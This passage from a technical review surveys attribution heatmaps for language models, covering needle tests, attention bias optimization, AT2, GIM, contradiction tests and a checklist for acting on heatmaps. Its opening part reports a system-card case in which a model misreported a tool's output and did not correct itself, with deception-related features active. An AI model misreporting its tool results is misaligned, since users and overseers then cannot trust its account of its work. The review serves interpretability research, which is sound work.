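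The false report could have been deliberate deception, and features related to deception were active in the transcript. Anthropic built an attribution graph to trace the number's source. One path led from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. A stronger path led from the user's question through a feature for numbers ending in 91. The model had computed 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool, and that earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its reply. Anthropic concludes that the false report came from competition between these two sources, not from an intention to deceive.

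The features related to deception became active after the model had written 491. A second method, in which a specially trained model describes internal states in words, also produced descriptions of a deceptive response at that point. Anthropic therefore thinks the model registered the discrepancy after writing the wrong report. The company calls the explanation "benign", which is a little generous, since the model could then have corrected itself in the next sentence.

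The case has the same structure as the passkey prompt with a conflicting room number. The two sources gave different answers, so the reply alone showed that the number hadn't come straight from the tool. The graph also showed that the model already had the right answer before the tool call. But the graph covers only one episode, and the system card doesn't report how often the fault occurs. It also reports no experiment in which the researchers suppressed the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492.

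A behavioural test could measure how often false reports occur and check the explanation for them. If a precomputed answer causes the false reports, they should be common on problems the model can solve without the tool and disappear when the tool returns something the model can't predict, such as a random number. If false reports continued when the output was unpredictable, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

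OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use attribution in a similar way in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They start from an earlier method that compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked out the features whose activity had changed most. A feature can change a lot without contributing to a particular bad reply, whereas attribution scores each feature by its contribution to that reply.

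For faults that recur across many prompts, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to tracing each one with gradients. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, they train a score for every internal component. At each training step, they randomly choose how many components to keep and replace the lower-scoring rest with values from a second, contrasting prompt. They then adjust the scores to preserve the original output as well as possible. On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next entry, and it beat every baseline they tested, including AttnLRP. However, it needs a set of matched prompts for one behaviour, such as sums with different numbers. Benchmark failures rarely come with a matching prompt, which is why Tan and colleagues chose a method that works on a single prompt.

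### Giving practitioners the same tools

Most of the people who read the graphs in these studies had helped develop the methods. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) examined how eight practitioners used a toolkit that included AttnLRP heatmaps.

The thesis borrows its terms from medicine. A symptom is a fault anyone can see in the output, such as a comma where the prompt forbids one. A sign is evidence that can only be found with an instrument, such as missing relevance on the word "commas". A failure pattern is a recurring combination of the two that has an explanation. The investigator starts from a symptom, forms a hypothesis, and chooses a method that could support or weaken it. Beekman also asks investigators to separate the knowledge a task requires from the knowledge the model has. On the MATH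 problem, that would mean finding out whether Qwen3-0.6B can compute 1.0175²⁰ at all before looking for words that caused the error.

All eight participants ran ordinary evaluations to get a baseline before looking deeper. They then compared runs, examples and metrics rather than relying on any single signal. They often couldn't go further because they had too little guidance on what a method's output meant and what to do about it. The toolkit also made it awkward to refine an analysis step by step, and limits on computing interrupted their work. In a questionnaire, they rated the toolkit as attractive and novel but below average for clarity.

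Having heatmaps was therefore not enough for these practitioners, which fits the low agreement between Tan and colleagues' annotators before they had settled their definitions. Eight people are too few to show which obstacle matters most. They were also asked to diagnose models that summarise or simplify text, where a poor answer often has no first wrong token from which to start a contrastive heatmap.

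## How far the heatmaps themselves can be trusted

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks heatmaps with a needle test, the kind of test on which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used heatmaps to check a model's results. When a model has copied a password out of a long irrelevant text, a good heatmap should put almost no relevance on the rest of that text. Every established method tested in the paper put most of the relevance on the irrelevant text.

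### The needle test turned on attribution methods

The needle gave the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin", words chosen so that the model couldn't know the answer from training. The prompt began with general instructions, continued with a long irrelevant text that contained the needle, and ended with a question about the password. The researchers first made sure that the model answered correctly. Each method then scored every token in the prompt for its contribution to "Yin". The researchers rescaled the scores to add up to one and calculated

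hit ratio = relevance on the instructions, the needle and the question / total relevance

The table shows the remainder, the share of relevance on irrelevant text, for the open model Mistral 7B. Each figure is an average over several needle positions. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

| Method | What it uses | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | Nothing | 92.8% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
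| Gradient norm | Size of the slope for each token | 89.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Gradient times input | Slope multiplied by the embedding | 86.4% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| TDD | Next-token predictions inside the model | 86.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| TokenSHAP | Removal of random sets of tokens | 84.5% | 89.7% | 96.3% |
| AtMan | Changes to the attention each token gets | 79.8% | 86.7% | 96.9% |
| AT2 | Attention heads with learned weights | 79.6% | 85.6% | 94.4% |
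| Attention bias optimization | Added attention that favours the answer | 54.7% | 72.2% | 84.6% |

The heatmaps would look better than these percentages suggest. The instructions, needle and question total about 72 tokens at either length, while the irrelevant text grows from about 928 tokens to 9,928. With AT2, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one in the short prompt and 8.2 times as much in the long one. By this measure AT2 got better as the prompt grew, and its hit ratio fell only because the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. Gradient norm hardly distinguished relevant from irrelevant tokens at either length, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.6.

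Some of the misplaced relevance would be visible, though. In an AT2 heatmap that Zhang and colleagues print, function words and punctuation in the irrelevant text stand out. The hit ratio can also overrate a method. A method that put all its relevance on the final question would score a perfect 1 without marking the needle, so the share on the needle alone would be more useful for finding out which passage a model used. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP or any other layer-wise relevance propagation method, so it doesn't show how well the heatmaps in most of the cases above would have scored.

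### Attention bias optimization

The researchers' remedy came from an experiment with three needles that gave different passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model consistently chose the first. They then added a number to the attention scores of the second needle's tokens, before the softmax that turns scores into weights. As they increased this number, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed from "Yin" to "Vin".

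Attention bias optimization, or ABO, searches for the additions that most favour a given answer:

1. Give each prompt token i an adjustable number αᵢ, and add it to that token's attention score in every head and layer.
2. Run the model and compute loss = −log p(answer) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ), where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1 and λ is a constant between 0.1 and 1.
3. Adjust the numbers to lower the loss, and repeat up to 50 to 200 times, depending on the length of the prompt.
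4. Use the final numbers as relevance scores.

Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's strength by about 7.4, so a token with 10% of a head's attention would rise to 45%. The first term of the loss rewards additions that make the answer more probable, and the second penalizes every addition, so only tokens that raise the answer's probability should keep a large one.

ABO had the best hit ratio at every length on all three models tested, but at 10,000 tokens it still assigned about 85% of its relevance to irrelevant text. The researchers note that it also needs a separate optimization for each prompt and that its results vary between runs.

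A second experiment gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which tokens should be relevant. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and checked whether a model could still answer questions about them. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 97% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
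| Same score for every token | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| ABO | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

ABO's advantage appears only when very little text remains. More surprisingly, gradient norm produced a useful ranking here despite its very poor hit ratio in the needle test. In that test it was barely better than giving every token the same score, but here its ranking preserved most of the text that mattered when half the tokens were removed.

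ABO also measures something slightly different from the other methods. It finds tokens that would make the answer more probable if they got more attention, but the model may not have depended on those tokens. In the 6300 prompt, extra attention to any of the three copies of the number would probably help, so we couldn't use ABO to tell which copy the model had used.

Adding attention is better suited to words that a model has neglected, and neglect was the most common pattern in the failures Tan and colleagues examined. Zhang and colleagues tried adding attention on 50 school mathematics problems that a small reasoning model had misread. In one problem, 20% of a class of 20 students take contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz. The model calculated 25% of all 20 students. With extra attention on "remaining", it calculated 25% of 16 and got the right answer.

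Adding attention in the same way corrected 45 of the 50 problems, but the researchers chose the words by hand, so this is evidence about added attention and not about ABO's heatmaps. They report no comparison with adding attention to other words or running the model again, either of which might have corrected a few problems. In one of the corrections they print, the final answer is 605 both before and after the change in attention.

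### Who is wrong, the model or the heatmap?

Zhang and colleagues assume that the model used the needle, so they count relevance on the surrounding text as the heatmap's error, while XRA counts it as the model's error. If a tester applied both methods to the 6300 prompt, the relevance on the room number would lower MambaLRP's score in one test and the Mamba model's score in the other. The tester would learn no more from both scores than from either one, because both come from the same disagreement between the heatmap and the expected source.

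The assumption is much safer for "Yin" than for 6300. The password appears only once, so it must have come from the needle, and deleting the needle can confirm this. The irrelevant text may also have contributed, since even blank filler can lower a model's performance, so a heatmap that assigns it some relevance might be correct.

To avoid this circularity, a tester needs a case in which the right heatmap is known in advance. One way to get one is to build the model by hand, like the one-input network in the first section that exposed an error in gradient times input. But success on a hand-built network is weak evidence that a heatmap method will work on a network with billions of learned weights.

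A tester can also check heatmaps on a real model by using sentences in which the words that should determine the answer are known. Grammar provides simple cases. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so a heatmap that contrasts "are" with "is" should show "keys" as evidence for "are" and "cabinet" as evidence against it. Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, although they scored the model's internal components rather than the words. Even in such simple sentences, a model might get the verb right by a cruder rule, such as agreement with the first noun.

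The remaining option is to change the input and check whether the output changes as the heatmap implies, as in the passkey prompt with a conflicting room number.

### Passages that contradict each other

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, October 2025) uses contradictions to establish where an answer came from. One question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model learned in training that the answer is Newport, but one passage puts the club in Ankara and another puts it in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it almost certainly used the first passage, because nothing else would have led to that answer.

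The researchers used four arrangements: one contradictory passage, one irrelevant passage with a tempting answer, two contradictory passages, and one of each kind. They ran five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared four types of heatmap:

- Feature ablation replaces each token with a padding token and measures the change in the answer's logit.
- Integrated gradients use a baseline of padding tokens.
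- The plain attention method takes the weights of one influential head in the last layer.
- MechLight, the researchers' own method, also takes the weights of one head, but searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one.

The researchers first checked how high each heatmap ranked the answer token in the passage the model had used. They averaged one divided by the rank, which gives 1 if the token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With two passages, MechLight scored 0.526, integrated gradients 0.436 and plain attention 0.162. Feature ablation varied the most and did badly on long passages.

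They then tested whether the five highest scores were enough to work out which of two passages the model had used. MechLight's scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty and feature ablation's removed 17.9%. Integrated gradients and plain attention removed little. So even with MechLight, someone who had only those scores would mostly be guessing.

All four methods did worse with longer texts, and each favoured one position. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the passage nearer the question, while the two attention methods favoured the earlier one. The bias remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so the content didn't cause it. A developer who compares two versions of a contract in one prompt could therefore get a heatmap that marks the wrong version because of its position.

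The ranking of the methods is less certain than these general weaknesses. The researchers computed integrated gradients with only 10 points along the path, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. MechLight may also have had an unfair advantage, because it uses a different criterion to select its head depending on which source the answer came from. Its scores could therefore reveal the source just because they come from different heads.

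It is also unclear whether a method's faithfulness score on masking tests predicts how well it shows whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. Sun and colleagues call it surprising that integrated gradients and attention did so badly at this, since both had scored well on faithfulness. Elsewhere, though, they say their results support a link between faithfulness and success at this task.

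### One decisive example among many

Developers often include a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. If the model misunderstands the task, it would help to know which example it relied on. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attribution methods can identify that example.

In one of their tasks, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Only one other example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then apply the rule to "i", and the right answer is "iii". A good method should therefore rank the "vvv" example first, or at least second after an example it needs for comparison.

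The researchers used six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models to solve the tasks and analysed only correct answers. They added up the scores of the tokens in each example and compared the totals. With ten examples in the prompt, choosing at random would identify the decisive one 10% of the time.

Erasure, which hides one example at a time, generally worked best. Among gradient-based methods, the simplest, gradient norm, tended to do best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Attention weights generally failed. A crude rule that picks the example spelled most like the question was fairly competitive, so beating chance isn't enough to make an attribution method worth using.

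Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model which example had helped it most worked better on them. However, asking the model became less accurate as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, while gradient methods held up or improved. A method that a developer has checked on a small model may therefore not work on a larger one, or vice versa.

Erasure should have been nearly perfect, because the designers believed that no one could solve the tasks without the decisive example. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. The two middle columns give its accuracy without the decisive example, with one column for each rule that could be correct.

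| Task (rule A or rule B) | Accuracy without the example, rule A | Accuracy without the example, rule B | Erasure ranks the example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb, or type of object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Tense of the verb, or first word | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective, or capital letters | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

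On three of the tasks, the model almost always used rule A when nothing indicated which rule to use. Hiding the decisive example therefore changed the answer when rule B was correct but not when rule A was, and erasure couldn't find the example if the answer stayed the same. Each rule was correct half the time, so erasure succeeded about half the time. The last task fits this explanation less well, because the model favored rule A only mildly overall. Perhaps it strongly favored one rule on each question, but which rule it favored varied between questions.

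Ye and colleagues treat these cases as failures of erasure, but the test could equally be at fault. If the model would have used rule A anyway, the decisive example may not have influenced its answer, and a low score would be correct. This is a milder form of the same circularity, because the researchers controlled the contents of the prompt but not the model's prior biases.

The results were worse when a model reasoned before answering. The researchers let a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write out its steps on the letter-adding task, then computed heatmaps for the final answer. The four methods ranked the decisive example first in 8.9% to 14.9% of cases, close to the 10% expected by chance. Erasure put 82.1% of its score on the model's own reasoning, compared with 35.4% for gradient norm. This emphasis on the reasoning may well be correct, because a model that has written down the rule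 can answer without the example. An investigator tracing the answer back to the prompt would also have to explain the step that stated the rule. Many current models reason at length, so a heatmap of their final answer alone may show little about the prompt's influence.

### Self-repair in attention

Redundant passages can hide each other's influence, as the bridge example in the first section showed. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, found that attention itself can cause this problem. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same value, 1, and ignores a third position that holds 0:

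output = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Removing the first position's attention score makes the softmax move its weight to the second position, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If both are removed, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

Gradients miss the influence as well. For a position with weight s and value v, the slope of the output with respect to its attention score is

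slope = s × (v − output)

For both active positions this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so a gradient method would give no credit to anything that made the head attend to them. Edin and colleagues found this effect in real models, where removing a head's two largest attention scores together consistently produced a larger change than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately.

Their correction, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), changes only the backward calculation, so the model's answer stays the same. The main step recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the attention scores by 2 to make the weights more even. In an invented example, three positions have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as before. The ordinary weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the slope for the first position is 0.0045. At the higher temperature, the weights are 0.468,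 0.468 and 0.063, and the slope rises to 0.0148. The third position, which holds a different value, now has enough weight to stop the two terms from cancelling almost completely.

GIM also treats as constant the scaling factor that layer normalization uses to keep the numbers in each layer at a standard size. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two computed quantities, a rule taken from AttnLRP.

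Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by masking tokens. GIM did best on most combinations of model and dataset, though AttnLRP beat it on several. The two smaller changes alone substantially improved on gradient times input. Adding the temperature step helped further on most models but sometimes made results worse on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. The researchers say they can't establish that the improvement came from correcting self-repair, because a higher temperature also changes the gradients in other ways.

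Redundant evidence also raises the question of what a heatmap should show. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. They argue that both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would still have died if one of them hadn't fired. But a cause that would have acted only if the first had failed deserves no credit, just as we wouldn't say that Archduke Franz Ferdinand died of a cancer he might have developed if he had survived.

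This standard seems right for a developer who wants to know what the model read, but it is wrong for one who wants to know what will happen if a document is removed from the prompt, because then the backup matters rather than the individual copy. You et al. used leave-one-out as the reference for correct scores, and a method that corrects for self-repair is designed to depart from it. A developer should decide which of the two questions matters before choosing a method.

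### The dispute over attention

Attention weights require no extra computation, so people keep using them despite the objections in the first section. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against them in *Attention is not Explanation*. Later evidence is more mixed. ContextCite's developers found that using attention to trace statements to passages was accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

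How far a heatmap can be trusted seems to depend heavily on which attention heads it shows. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model lists the distances of an American football player's three field goals. One head attends strongly to those three numbers in the match report, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads would obscure the useful head's pattern.

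Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

score(passage) = Σₕ θₕ × attention from head h to the passage

To find the coefficients θ, the researchers delete random parts of many training prompts, measure how the probability of the model's reply changes, and adjust θ until the scores predict those changes. This requires many runs, but they only have to do it once for each model. After that, AT2 can score a new prompt from the attention weights that the model computes anyway.

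Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 is about as reliable as methods that delete text afresh for every prompt, and several times more efficient. They also used it to remove unimportant text before a model answered questions, which improved the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' needle test, AT2 was the best of the established methods on Mistral 7B. But because AT2 learns from deletions, it has the same weakness as the deletion methods. If a passage usually has a backup, deleting it does little, so AT2 learns to predict a small effect.

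Sun and colleagues' results fit the same view of attention. Their best method and the one that ranked the answer token lowest both display the weights of a single head, and differ mainly in how they choose that head. Attention weights can evidently contain good information about what a model read. But finding the heads that contain it requires measuring what they write or what happens when text is removed, and a heatmap of average attention skips that step.

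### What to check before acting on a heatmap

Suppose an assistant correctly states that a contract has a notice period of three months. The prompt contains both this year's contract and last year's, which give the same period, and a heatmap marks last year's. Before anyone rewrites the prompt or removes old contracts from the collection, they should ask for the following:

- **The token and the alternative.** The heatmap should explain "three", preferably against another number. A heatmap for "months" would show little about the choice of contract.
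- **The same heatmap with the contracts swapped.** If the relevance stays with whichever contract comes first, it reflects position.
- **Results on prompts with a known source.** The tester gives the two contracts different periods in prompts of about the same length, and counts how often the heatmap marks the contract that supplied the answer. A random ranking and a crude rule, such as always marking the last number, show how much of that success is easy to get.
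- **Heatmaps from ordinary correct answers.** A pattern that looks like a fault may be just as common when nothing is wrong. Someone who doesn't know which cases are suspicious should judge them, since annotators can disagree badly about what a heatmap shows.
- **A change with a predicted result.** If last year's period becomes seven months and the assistant then answers "seven", last year's contract can clearly override this year's. If it still answers "three", the old contract doesn't override the new one, even if the heatmap was right about the original prompt.
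- **Removal of both periods.** If the assistant still answers "three" with neither period in the prompt, it may be relying on a third copy or on what is usual in such contracts.
- **A trial of the remedy.** The proposed change to the prompt or the collection should reduce errors on contracts that played no part in the diagnosis.

The last three checks need no access to the model's internals. If there is time for only one check, the best one is to change last year's period to seven months, because this directly tests the error that would matter to a user.
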